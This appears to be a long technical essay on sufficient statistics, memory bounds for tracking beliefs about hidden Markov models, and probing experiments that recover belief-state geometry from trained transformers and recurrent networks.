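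The number 2p + 1 comes from counting dimensions. A pair of states has 2p coordinates, and requiring a feature to have the same value for both states adds one equation. With 2p + 1 features there are more equations than coordinates, so generally no two distinct states agree on every feature. Similarly, a curve drawn in a plane often crosses itself, but a typical curve in three-dimensional space doesn't.

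The triangle that contains the Mess3 fractal has such a polynomial description, although the fractal does not. Five random features are therefore enough for Mess3, but two well-chosen coordinates would also be enough.

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi tested their method on the movements of one *C. elegans* worm, with 41 measurements at each of 3,395 time steps. The method predicted best with three features, the smallest number they tried. This is consistent with a predictive state of very few dimensions, but using fewer features may also have helped because it leaves less to estimate from a short series.

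### Finitely many states

Rounding is a separate reason a network may have to approximate. A recurrent state with W coordinates of 16 bits each can take at most 2¹⁶ᵂ values, so it can't represent infinitely many beliefs exactly, whatever their dimension.

The simple nonunifilar source has beliefs on a line, and after n ones the chance of a 0 is n/(2(n + 1)), which is different for every n. A machine with K states that reads an unbroken run of ones must return within K steps to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle of predictions. It must therefore be wrong after some runs, even though one exact real number would be enough to track the belief.

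*What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* cites another theorem by Svete and Cotterell that covers the general case. Recurrent language models with finite precision are equivalent to deterministic probabilistic finite automata, in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) notes that some nondeterministic automata have no deterministic equivalent. The simple nonunifilar source, which has only two hidden states, is one of them.

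The type of arithmetic can matter even when a process has finitely many predictive states. In the Even process, which Riechers and colleagues used to train transformers, the number of 1s between two 0s is always even. After the first 0, an observer can predict the process by knowing only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. Nowak and colleagues show that diagonal state-space models, which update each coordinate of the state separately, can't track this in floating-point arithmetic if their multipliers are nonnegative. The same architecture can track it with unsigned integers.

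A transformer's cache grows with the context, so its total memory isn't limited to a fixed number of states. But at fixed precision its final vector has finitely many possible values, so it can produce only finitely many next-token distributions. It therefore also can't match the simple nonunifilar source after every run of ones. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that transformers are more limited at fixed precision than when precision grows with the input. The limit may matter only for very long runs, since a single 64-bit number can distinguish the beliefs about the source's hidden state for runs of up to about 95 million ones.

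## How much is lost with a summary of fixed size

A summary of fixed size can be inexact and still lose very little. It can lose information because it has too few coordinates or because it stores them with too few bits. In a smooth family with one unknown parameter, a single well-chosen coordinate typically loses only as much information as a few observations contain, however large the sample. For a hidden Markov model with known probabilities, a few bits can be enough to approximately answer any question about the future, but generating a long continuation takes more bits.

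### Asymptotic sufficiency

The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ is the value of θ at which the likelihood of the sample is largest. Let L(θ) be the log-likelihood of n independent observations. Its slope at θ̂ is zero, so near the peak

L(θ) ≈ L(θ̂) − ½J(θ − θ̂)²,

where J = −L″(θ̂) measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. Statisticians call J the observed information.

In a large sample, J grows in proportion to n, and the plausible values of θ lie within about 1/√n of θ̂. For these values, the quadratic term is of order 1, and the next term is of order n × n^(−3/2), or 1/√n, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Two numbers, θ̂ and J, then describe the likelihood almost completely wherever it isn't negligible.

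Even θ̂ alone is nearly enough. Without J, we can use its expected value nI, where I is the Fisher information in one observation. J usually differs from nI by about √n, so this replacement changes the log-likelihood by about 1/√n over the plausible range. If we keep J and replace the cubic term with its expected value, the error is about 1/n.

Fisher had this idea in the 1920s, and Lucien Le Cam developed it into a general theory from the 1950s on. Le Cam calls a statistic asymptotically sufficient if it is exactly sufficient for some other family of distributions, and no test on the sample can distinguish that family from the true one as n grows. The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem doesn't exclude such statistics, since it concerns only exact sufficiency. The asymptotic result needs a regular family, which means roughly that the density is smooth in θ, the number of parameters is fixed,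 and different parameter values give clearly different distributions.

Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, bound the loss when θ has d coordinates. In a large sample the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on θ̂, so a summary of d coordinates is "approximately sufficient". After rescaling to the posterior's width, the expected squared distance between the exact posterior and the approximate one is at most of order log n/n. They also prove that a neural network can learn such a summary from a number of simulated datasets that grows only as a power of n. With one parameter and one number per observation, that power is 3.5, ignoring logarithmic factors.

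### Efron's curvature

Efron (1975), in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*, measured how far a one-parameter family is from being exponential with a single component. Let s be the derivative of log p(x|θ) with respect to θ, and s′ the second derivative. In an exponential family with one component, both are linear functions of T(x), so s determines s′. In other families, s′ also has a part that no linear function of s reproduces, and Efron's curvature γ² is the variance of that part on a suitable scale:

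γ² = [Var(s′) − Cov(s, s′)²/Var(s)] / Var(s)².

As *Efron's curvature of the structural gradient model* (2010) notes, this number doesn't depend on how one parameterises the family.

The curvature determines how much information θ̂ loses. The whole sample has Fisher information nI. The information in θ̂ is less than this by an amount that approaches γ²I as n grows, according to Efron's version of a theorem of Fisher's, given in *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026). Each observation contributes I, so the loss is equivalent to about γ² observations. Fisher interpreted the loss this way in 1925, according to *Distributed Estimation, Information Loss and Exponential Families* (2014), which adds that no other estimator with the same large-sample accuracy loses less information.

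For the Cauchy family, the calculation is short if we write x − θ = tan φ. The angle φ is then equally likely to take any value between −π/2 and π/2, and

s = sin 2φ, s′ = −cos 2φ − cos² 2φ.

The variance of s is 1/2, the variance of s′ is 5/8, and their covariance is zero by symmetry. So γ² = (5/8)/(1/4) = 2.5. Reducing a large Cauchy sample to θ̂ loses the information in about two and a half observations, whether the sample has a thousand observations or a million. An exact continuous summary would have to keep every observation.

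The amount of information lost depends heavily on the choice of coordinate. The median of a Cauchy sample also estimates the centre, but its variance in large samples is π²/(4n), compared with 2/n for θ̂. It therefore loses about 19% of the information at every large sample size, equivalent to discarding 190,000 of a million observations. The proportion lost is even larger in small samples. By the measure in *Generalized Estimators, Slope, Efficiency, and Fisher Information Bounds* (2022), reducing 15 Cauchy observations to their median loses the information in more than four of them.

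*A geometrical perspective on parametric psychometric models* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the effects of curvature become negligible once n is larger than 8γ². For the Cauchy family, this threshold is 20 observations.

In small samples, the missing number J can matter. The Cauchy samples (0, 0) and (−1, 1) both have θ̂ = 0, but J is 4 for the first and 0 for the second, where the likelihood has a flat top. Lindsay and Li (1997), in *On Second-Order Optimality of the Observed Fisher Information*, give a geometric example in which a normal observation in the plane has its mean on a known circle, at an unknown angle. The longer the observed vector is, the more accurately we can estimate the angle.

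Suppose the circle has radius 1, each coordinate has variance 1, and there are ten observations. θ̂ is the angle of their sum, and J is the sum's length. Sums of length 7 and 13 that point in the same direction give the same estimate, but the standard errors are about 0.38 and 0.28 radians. The curvature is γ² = 1, so keeping only the angle loses about one observation's worth of information. Keeping both the angle and the length loses nothing, because this is an exponential family whose sufficient statistic has two components.

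These figures assume that someone computes θ̂ from the whole sample. An observer who has discarded the earlier observations can only approximate the update. When x arrives, the observer can add s/J to the old estimate and subtract s′ from J, with both derivatives taken at the old estimate. This works well if the old estimate is close to the new peak. It can go wrong early in a sequence of Cauchy observations, when the likelihood may have several peaks and the observer has stored only one.

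### Summaries of a hundred observations

Akdemir (2025) measured the loss numerically in *Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference*, using 100 datasets of 100 observations each. The test reconstructs the log-likelihood from a summary, divides it by n, and records the largest error over all values of θ.

For normal observations with unknown mean and standard deviation, the error is 1.74 per observation if the summary is the sum alone. Adding the sum of squares reduces it to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. For Cauchy observations with an unknown centre, Akdemir used quantiles of the sample as the summary. The error was 1.36 with one quantile and still 0.54 with eight.

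The contrast between a sudden drop and a gradual decline is what the theorem predicts. But Akdemir chose these summaries by hand, so 0.54 isn't the best that eight numbers can do. One number can do better. If the centre is θ̂, the expected value of log p(x|θ) for a Cauchy observation is

−log π − log(4 + (θ − θ̂)²).

Someone who stored only θ̂ could typically use this formula to reconstruct the average log-likelihood of 100 observations to within about 0.2. This is because the log density of a single observation, evaluated at the true centre, has a standard deviation of 1.8, and averaging over 100 observations divides this by ten.

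An error of 0.54 per observation is also large by Akdemir's standard. Akdemir proves that compression preserves tests and estimates if the largest error in any log-likelihood ratio for the whole sample approaches zero, because tests and estimates depend on these ratios. With eight quantiles, the largest error is 0.30 per observation, or 30 for the whole sample. It may occur at pairs of parameter values far from the truth, so inference near the peak of the likelihood can be better than one would expect from an error of 30.

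A trained summary has the same problem. Akdemir trained a network to compress 1,000 observations, each with ten coordinates, into 16 numbers. The observations came from a mixture of three normal distributions whose means, 30 numbers in all, were unknown. Over 50 settings of the means, the reconstructed log-likelihoods had a correlation of 0.987 with the true ones, but the largest error in a log-likelihood ratio was 0.21 per observation, or 210 over the whole sample.

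A summary loses less when it only has to answer a narrow question. In a simulated clinical trial, five hospitals with 200 patients each tested whether a treatment worked. For the linear regression they used, 16 numbers per hospital were exactly sufficient. Akdemir also tried sending only eight, chosen to preserve information about the treatment. In 500 simulated trials with a treatment effect of 0.3, the analysis detected the effect 98.8% of the time with the eight numbers and 99.8% with the complete data.

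### Rounding a belief about a hidden state

A summary with enough coordinates still has to store them in a limited number of bits. For ridge regression, halving the error takes one more bit for each free entry of the stored matrix, and beliefs about hidden states follow a similar rule. *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) studies hidden Markov models with known probabilities in which every hidden state can follow every other. After each symbol, the observer keeps one of K labels, which takes log₂ K bits, rounded up.

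The main example is an alarm with two hidden regimes, quiet and busy. At each step the alarm sounds with probability 0.1 in the quiet regime and 0.9 in the busy one. The regime then stays the same with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. The observer's belief is the probability u that the next regime is busy. The odds u/(1 − u) are convenient to track. An alarm multiplies the odds by 9 and silence divides them by 9. The possible switch then pulls the odds back towards 1, so they always end up between 1/4 and 4.

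Suppose the observer rounds the logarithm of the odds to the nearest point on a grid after every step. The rounded belief is slightly wrong, and the next update starts from the wrong value. But each update also brings the stored log-odds closer to the true ones, as it does for two observers of Mess3 who start with different beliefs. Here it shrinks the error to at most 0.6 of its size. If each rounding adds at most η, the total error can never exceed

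η + 0.6η + 0.36η + … = 2.5η.

The effect of each rounding error in the filter therefore fades over time. This contraction depends on the hidden state changing. An unknown parameter stays fixed, so the factor would be 1 instead of 0.6, and rounding errors could accumulate with every observation.

A small error in the belief causes only a small error in the answer to any question about the future. The probability of a future event B is

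(1 − u) × P(B if the next regime is quiet) + u × P(B if the next regime is busy).

If the stored values of u and 1 − u are both within a factor of e^ε of the true ones, so is this sum. This holds whether B is an alarm at the next step or an alarm at some point in the next million steps, because the belief affects the sum only through the weights u and 1 − u.

For ε = 0.1, which allows an error of about 10% in any probability, η can be 0.04. A grid of 71 points is fine enough, and one more label stores the initial belief exactly. Starting from that belief, the observer reaches only 29 of the 72 labels, so five bits are enough to answer every question about the future of the alarm to this accuracy, at any horizon.

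Halving ε doubles the number of grid points and so adds one bit of memory. With m hidden states, it adds m − 1 bits, one for each coordinate of the belief. The memory is thus of order log(1/ε). For models with two hidden states and positive probabilities, Feng and Meng prove that every observer needs memory of at least this order, unless the observations are independent, in which case no memory is needed.

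Mess3 also satisfies the conditions for the upper bound. Its contraction factor is 17/19, so the accumulated rounding error is at most 9.5 times the error from a single rounding. For ε = 0.1, Feng and Meng's formula gives about 304,000 labels, or 19 bits. The belief states of Mess3 form an infinite fractal, but 19 bits are enough to give every probability about its future to within about 10%.

### Generating the future symbol by symbol

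A language model also has to produce a continuation. It draws a symbol from its predicted distribution, updates its state with that symbol, and draws again. Feng and Meng consider generators that start from a fixed state and update by a fixed rule, so the symbols emitted so far determine the current state.

The probability of a continuation of T symbols is a product of T factors, one for each step, so errors in the logarithms of the factors can add up. The generator can keep the total error in the log probability within ε by keeping the error at each step within ε/T. For two hidden states, this takes on the order of T/ε labels, or log₂(T/ε) bits plus a constant.

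A more lenient standard is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average over true continuations of log(true probability/generator's probability). KL grows with the square of small errors, so a precision of about √(ε/T) at each step is enough, which halves the leading term in the number of bits.

For the alarm with ε = 0.1, Feng and Meng constructed observers and generators of these sizes and proved lower limits on what any design would need:

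| Task | Horizon | Labels in the construction | Bits | Proved minimum number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer any question about the future | any | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Generate, with every continuation's log probability within 0.1 | 100 | 257 | 9 | 6 |
| Generate, with every continuation's log probability within 0.1 | 10,000 | 3,139 | 12 | 11 |
| Generate, with total KL at most 0.1 | 100 | 51 | 6 | 4 |
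| Generate, with total KL at most 0.1 | 10,000 | 183 | 8 | 11 |

The minimum of six comes from six histories of five symbols each. For any two of them, either the probability of two alarms in a row or the probability of two silences in a row differs by a factor of more than e^0.2. If two of these histories shared a label, the observer would give the same answer after both, and one answer can't be within a factor of e^0.1 of both true values.

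The gap between 29 and 3,139 reflects the sizes of two particular constructions, and better designs could be smaller than either. A general lower bound implies that generation must eventually require a larger design.

### The quantisation lower bound

Feng and Meng compare the generator with the true source one step at a time. Because the emitted symbols determine the generator's state, the total KL is the sum of the expected KL at each step, where the symbols of the true sequence update the generator's state.

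At any one step, a generator with K labels has at most K next-symbol distributions to choose from. The true next-symbol distribution depends on the whole past and may take infinitely many values. Let D_K be the smallest possible average squared distance between the true distribution and the nearest of K fixed ones. (The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.) Pinsker's inequality states that KL is at least twice the squared distance, so the average loss at each step is at least 2D_K. For a stationary source and a generator that must be ready to forecast at any time, the total therefore satisfies

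ε ≥ 2T·D_K.

If the true distribution takes infinitely many values, D_K is positive for every K, so any fixed number K of labels fails once T exceeds ε/(2D_K).

How fast the memory must grow depends on how quickly D_K falls as K increases. Suppose the probability of an alarm were spread evenly over an interval of length ℓ. The best K values would be evenly spaced, so D_K would be ℓ²/(12K²), and the bound would require K ≥ ℓ√(T/(6ε)). A continuation four times as long would then need twice as many labels, or one more bit of memory.

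The actual beliefs are spread unevenly. After a silence u lies between 0.22 and 0.38, after an alarm it lies between 0.62 and 0.78, and repeated updates leave smaller gaps inside each interval. These gaps make the beliefs easier to cover with a few values. Feng and Meng therefore bound the probability that the belief falls in a short interval. They find that for every source with two hidden states, positive probabilities and dependent observations, the probability for an interval of length h is at most a constant times a positive power of h. So K must grow at least as fast as some positive power of T/ε, and the number of bits is of order log(T/ε).

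The constants in these bounds are loose. In the alarm example, the lower bound grows as 0.065 log₂(T/ε) bits, while the constructions use 0.5 log₂(T/ε) bits for total KL and log₂(T/ε) bits for the stricter standard. The explicit formula for the minimum number of labels passes 29 only when T is about 10²⁸. The logarithmic growth is certain, but for continuations of realistic length, these bounds don't prove that generating from this source takes more labels than answering questions about it.

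In a simulation at a practical scale, with a grid of 17 beliefs, the error in the log probability of an unbroken run of alarms grew in proportion to the run's length. Feng and Meng then added two grid points, one for the belief that endless alarms lead to and one for the belief that endless silence leads to. The error on that run stopped growing, but the average KL over all continuations still rose in proportion to T.

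### Private randomness and error per token

The error no longer depends on T if the generator can store a random choice that it doesn't output. At the start of a forecast, it draws a regime at random, busy with probability u and quiet otherwise. It then discards the belief and simulates the alarm, emitting symbols and switching regimes with the true probabilities. Because it uses the approximate belief only once, the error is the same for ten symbols as for ten million. This takes 31 labels, the observer's 29 and two more for the simulated regimes, which still fit in five bits.

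This is consistent with the lower bound because the emitted symbols no longer determine the generator's state. Two runs that have produced the same symbols can be in different regimes. The generator therefore doesn't have to compute the probability of each regime from its own output, which is the calculation that required more and more precision. A language model could do something similar by emitting an extra token that identifies the regime and is hidden from the reader. Feng and Meng show that auxiliary symbols of this kind can carry the private state.

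The other way to remove T is to allow a fixed error per token. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, is the exponential of the average log loss per token. If the permitted excess loss per token is a, the total budget is aT. T then cancels from the lower bound, which becomes a ≥ 2D_K. For the same two-state sources, the memory is of order log(1/a) for continuations of any length.

How much KL is acceptable depends on the use. If the total KL is at most 0.1, no test can distinguish real continuations from generated ones with more than about 61% accuracy, however long they are. An excess loss of 0.001 per token raises perplexity by only 0.1%, but over 10,000 tokens it adds up to a KL of 10, and a test that compares a continuation's probability under the two distributions would then usually succeed. So a state large enough for good perplexity can be too small to generate long continuations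 whose overall distribution is close to the real one.

### Recurrent students of a transformer

The step-by-step argument also applies without a hidden Markov model, such as when engineers distil a transformer (the teacher) into a recurrent or state-space network (the student) that learns to imitate its outputs. For a fixed prompt, a student that carries b bits from one token to the next can produce at most 2ᵇ next-token distributions at each step, because its weights are fixed and its updates involve no hidden randomness. The total KL between teacher and student is therefore at least twice the sum, over all T steps, of the error left by the best set of 2ᵇ distributions for that step.

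This holds for every architecture and training method. The b bits must cover everything the student carries forward, including the states of all its layers and any attention cache. If the cache grows with the context, so does the number of available distributions, and the bound weakens.

To turn this into a memory requirement, one has to know how varied the teacher's predictions are. If the average error left by K distributions is at least cK^(−2/d) over the relevant range of K, the student needs at least

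(d/2) log₂(2cT/ε)

bits. The exponent d is a kind of fractal dimension of the teacher's next-token distributions. Feng and Meng don't measure it for any language model, though they expect it to be large when the predictions vary in many directions.

The constant c can't exceed 1, so for T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 the bound requires at most about 8.8d bits. A student with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits has 65,536 bits, so the bound excludes it only if d exceeds roughly 7,400. If the teacher's final vector has 4,096 coordinates, the teacher's next-token distributions span at most 4,096 dimensions, so the bound is unlikely to rule out a student of this size.

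The bound also affects how to measure a student. Running the student on continuations that the teacher generated and adding up the KL at each token gives the total KL exactly. Averaging over passages from a text corpus does not give this total, nor does letting the student use the teacher's cache during the test.

The true requirement may be far higher than the bound, because the bound counts only the distributions the student needs at each step, not what it has to remember for later steps. For example, when a source repeats a random string after a marker, a recurrent student has to remember the whole string. But each next-token distribution during the repetition puts all its probability on one token, so one label per token in the vocabulary would satisfy the bound.

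### Keeping a count up to date

In a second example, Feng and Meng calculate how much memory it takes to keep information for later use. Each new bit in a sequence is a copy of the bit n places earlier, flipped with a probability slightly below one half. The number of ones among the last n bits determines the probability that the next n bits will all be ones. For n = 512, this count has 513 possible values, so ten bits are enough to store it.

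Ten bits can store the number of ones among the last 512 bits, but they aren't enough to keep that count current. When a new bit arrives, the oldest bit leaves the window, and the observer has to know whether that bit was a one. Keeping the count exact for every possible history requires storing all 512 bits.

Approximation helps, but only up to a point. If the mean squared error of the count may be E², the memory required is of order

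n/(1 + E²) + log n

bits, as long as E² is at most some fixed fraction of n below one quarter. (At n/4, the observer can always guess n/2 and store nothing.) The first term comes from the bits about to leave. Divide the window into blocks of L bits. As new bits arrive, the changes in the estimated count reveal how many ones each departing block contained, so the state must already have held that information. The number of ones in a block varies by about √L/2. If this is well above E, the state has to contain at least about one bit for the block, and there are n/L blocks.

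Suppose n = 512, the flip probability is 0.49, and the observer wants a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1 in the logarithm of the forecast probability. This allows an error of about 2.5 in the count. Feng and Meng's estimator uses 47 bits to store the counts of the last six complete blocks of 99 bits and the count of the current partial block. Keeping the error within 0.1 on every possible history, instead of on average, takes between 102 and 174 bits.

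This has very little effect on the loss on the next bit. A predictor that stores nothing and gives every new bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1 has an excess loss of only about 0.0002 per bit.

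## What trained networks have been found to store

The bounds on memory concern what a network could do with the best possible weights. To find out what training produces, researchers train small networks on processes whose optimal predictions they can calculate. They then look for the belief state or the sufficient statistic in the activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Their main tool is the linear probe. They run many sequences through the network, record the activations for each, and use linear regression to find the weighted sums of activations that come closest to the true belief state.

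### The Mess3 fractal in a transformer

The first result of this kind came in 2024, when Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3. A linear map from the 64 coordinates of its final residual stream reproduced the fractal of belief states with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which means a typical error was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A regression on 64 coordinates might produce an attractive shape by chance, so Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs among the contexts and fitted the map again. The new map sent every context to the centre of the triangle. With the original beliefs, a map fitted to 20% of the contexts worked about as well on the other 80%. The error of the fit to the original beliefs fell gradually during training, along with the network's prediction loss.

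Mess3 can't show whether a network stores more than it needs to predict the next symbol, because the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. The probability that the next symbol is a is 0.66 times the belief in the first hidden state plus 0.11, and the same rule holds for b and c. Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second transformer on a process that emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and then starts again. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities.

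The transformer's activations distinguished these states. The true distances between belief states explained 95% of the variance in the distances recovered from the activations, while the distances between next-symbol distributions explained only 31%. But the probe needed the activations from all layers at once, because no single layer, including the last, gave a good fit. A transformer can work this way because its final vector only has to determine the next-symbol distribution.

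These processes have three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the transformer uses the beliefs they found to compute its predictions.

### Recurrent networks and more general processes

Riechers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a transformer, a plain recurrent network, a GRU and an LSTM. (The last two are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of the state changes at each step.) Each network had four layers of width 64 and read eight symbols. The four processes were Mess3, Bloch Walk, Moon and the process whose run lengths follow a decaying oscillation. In all sixteen combinations of architecture and process, a linear map from the activations of all layers reproduced the predictive vectors.

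The same regression on untrained networks gave a much larger error, so the shapes don't come simply from having many activations to combine. Riechers and colleagues also tried a different target, the states of an order-3 Markov approximation, which predicts from the last three symbols alone. For Bloch Walk this approximation has 4³ = 64 states, which matches the width of the networks. For every pair of contexts, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two target vectors and compared it with the cosine recovered from the activations. This table gives the R², the share of variance explained, for the transformer and the LSTM:

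| Process | Exact predictive vectors | Order-3 approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

The low values in the last column are partly due to the choice of target. In the Markov approximation, many pairs of contexts have either identical or perpendicular vectors, and activations that change gradually from one context to another can't reproduce that. The comparison rules out a network that only looks up the last three symbols, but it leaves many other approximations possible.

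The oscillating process gives further evidence that networks store more than the next prediction. It has only two symbols, so one number describes the next-symbol distribution, but its predictive vector has three free coordinates. A recurrent network is expected to store this extra information, because its state must determine the predictive state for the network to predict every symbol optimally. This argument does not require the relationship between the two states to be linear.

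### What a linear fit shows about exactness

A probe computes its output from the activations, so the activations contain at least as much information about the belief as that output does. If the probe's error is small on new contexts, the network can have lost only a limited amount of information about the belief.

An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, far more than rounding error, so it doesn't show that the loss is zero. An error of 0.02 hides any finer detail in the fractal, and an average over contexts gives little weight to rare ones. Riechers and colleagues write that networks can represent these models "up to machine precision", but that claim is about what the architecture allows.

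A poor linear fit shows even less, because the network may store the exact belief in a nonlinear form. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts the process of two random bits and their comparison, although its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly.

Short contexts also limit what these experiments can show about width. Eight Mess3 symbols can be stored without loss in 24 coordinates, three for each position, with a 1 marking the symbol that occurred. A network with 64 coordinates could store the whole context this way. A linear probe would recover the exact belief poorly from such a record, though, because the belief isn't a sum of separate contributions from each position. The good fits therefore show that the networks have already done most of the computation that Bayes' rule requires.

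### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a single-layer transformer deals with this on Mess3. Attention first adds up contributions from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms the result at each position separately.

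After attention, the activations already form a fractal, but it isn't the fractal of belief states. Attention treats each symbol as if it were the only one. It starts from equal belief in the three hidden states. For a symbol n places back, it adds

(1 − 3x)ⁿ × (the belief that this symbol alone would justify − the equal belief),

where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two hidden states.

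In one of the trained models, x was 0.15 and each state emitted its own letter with probability 0.6. A symbol's weight is then multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. After an a and then a b, the formula gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The gap is larger after a long run of a's, where the formula approaches 0.93 for the first state and the exact belief approaches 0.82. A second a is weaker evidence than the first because the observer already expected it, and the formula can't account for this because it treats each symbol's contribution separately. The MLP corrects for this by stretching some parts of the first fractal and compressing others so that it resembles the fractal of belief states.

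The formula also predicts that the network's attention weights will fall by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, and that the vectors attention adds will point towards the corners of a triangle. Piotrowski and colleagues found both patterns, but the token vectors at the first two positions had the opposite sign from the one predicted, and they can't explain why. The formula fits best when each state emits its own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

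Values of x above 1/3 provide a sharper test. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the contributions should alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. As expected, a transformer with one attention head failed to reproduce the beliefs. A transformer with two heads succeeded because the contributions of the two heads pointed in opposite directions.

The sum that attention computes resembles the packed number z′ = (x + z)/k because, in both, a symbol's weight shrinks by a constant factor with each step back in the context. With a factor of 0.55, no two contexts of the same length give exactly the same sum. So in principle, an MLP could convert the sum into the exact belief for every context in the experiment, each at most ten symbols long. Piotrowski and colleagues describe the learned conversion as a continuous warping and leave its mathematical properties to future work.

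### Networks that use fewer dimensions than the joint belief

The 2026 work on factored representations examines how many dimensions a network uses when both a long summary and a short one are available. The training data combined three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, whose joint predictive vector has 242 free coordinates but depends on only ten numbers.

Shai and colleagues measured how many principal components they needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. (Principal components are perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the activations vary along them.) The joint vector would need 135 and the factored vector ten. A transformer of width 120 needed about 100 before training and 11 after. It was too narrow to hold the full joint vector, so they also trained transformers of width 480, which were wide enough. These also learned the factored vector. Each of the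 five processes had its own plane in the activations, and the planes were nearly perpendicular.

Ten dimensions are enough here for a process whose linear dimension is 243. This weakens an inference in the 2024 paper, which took the Mess3 fractal to suggest that minimal loss requires as many residual-stream dimensions as a minimal model has states.

Next, Shai and colleagues made the short summary inexact by sometimes replacing the true token with a random one. An observer can't tell whether a given token is real, and only real tokens contain information about all five processes. This uncertainty makes the beliefs about the processes depend on one another, so ten numbers no longer capture them exactly.

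The transformers still compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, whatever the noise level. They later expanded slowly into more dimensions, and expanded further when there was more noise. With noise of 5% or less, they hardly expanded. A network of width 120 can use many more than ten dimensions, so in this case the approximation comes from training, not from a shortage of width.

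The tendency was weaker in recurrent networks. About ten components accounted for 95% of the variance in a plain recurrent network of width 32, and about 16 did in one of width 64. An LSTM's activations were spread over more dimensions, even at width 32. A plain network of width 256 was wide enough to hold the joint vector but remained much closer to the factored summary.

These counts measure variance, not information, so the remaining 5% of the variance could include directions that matter for some predictions. The counts are therefore not dimensions in the sense of the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem.

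### Probes for sufficient statistics

In all of these experiments, the network could learn the process's probabilities during training. Zhang and colleagues instead used new parameters for each sequence. They trained three-layer transformers with 128-coordinate vectors on draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, a coin of unknown bias, and an exponential distribution with unknown mean. All three are exponential families, so one or two sums over the draws are sufficient statistics.

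Linear probes recovered the sufficient statistics from the vector at the last position, even for sequences unlike the training data, such as normal samples whose means clustered around 5 instead of 1. The probes could recover the variance as well as the mean, although Zhang and colleagues note that the network could minimise its loss by always predicting the mean of what it has seen, which doesn't require the variance. A probe can therefore find information that the network doesn't need for its task.

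A probe also tested whether the network simply memorised the data. From the vector at the tenth position, it recovered the tenth observation perfectly but the first nine only roughly. This shows compression within one vector, although the transformer as a whole still has the earlier observations in its key–value cache.

For a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and 64 symbols, the probe identified the most probable next state with 91% accuracy. It was only 60% accurate for a closely related quantity, the next state according to the single most probable path through the hidden states. This difference suggests that the network represents the belief itself and not just something correlated with it.

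One of their tests used a family of distributions that isn't exponential. The points in each sequence were drawn uniformly from one of 784 rectangles, and a probe tried to recover the posterior over all 784 from the network's 128 coordinates. As with the uniform distribution, the extremes and the number of points determine the posterior. The probe's accuracy was 87% after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. When the grid had some gaps much narrower than others, so that the answer depended on finer distinctions, accuracy fell to 66% after 20 points and 88.5% after 50.

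### Likelihood ratios in context

One can probe a network's activations or compare its outputs with the optimal ones. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, gave two-layer transformers a set of labelled points from two normal distributions and had them predict which distribution a new point came from. The distributions changed with every set. The best possible answer depends on the new point's log-likelihood ratio, which a network can estimate from just a few sums for each label.

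In one task the two distributions had different variances, and in the other they had different means:

| Task | Transformer | Oracle that knows the distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Different variances | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Different means | 78.3% | 84.6% |

The oracle doesn't have to estimate the distributions from examples. Even a perfect Bayesian with the same examples as the network would do somewhat worse than the oracle, so the network's errors don't account for the whole gap.

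The outputs show more clearly that the network approximates. In the variance task, their rank correlation with the log-likelihood ratio was 0.98, but their ordinary correlation was only 0.60. Good classification requires little more than ranking points correctly, but an exact posterior also requires the right values. In the task with different means, the ordinary correlation was 0.86, and it fell to 0.57 when Chaudhry and Gadkari moved both distributions much farther from the origin than in training. The network seems to have learned a rule that works over the range of its training data.

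### Does anything else affect the output?

Probes test whether a network has the sufficient statistic, but an optimal predictor should also ignore everything else. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant information affects the output.

Their transformers play bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards. The network takes a record of past actions and rewards as input and outputs a probability for each action. Earlier theoretical work had shown that an ideally trained network of this kind would carry out posterior sampling, a standard strategy also known as Thompson sampling. This strategy draws a possible set of average rewards from the posterior and takes the action with the highest average reward in that set.

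If the rewards are normal with known variance, the number of times the player took each action and the total reward from it are sufficient. Chen and colleagues changed the records in two ways that preserve these numbers. They either sorted the entries by reward or replaced the rewards from each action with their average plus noise that sums to zero. A posterior sampler would give the same probabilities before and after either change.

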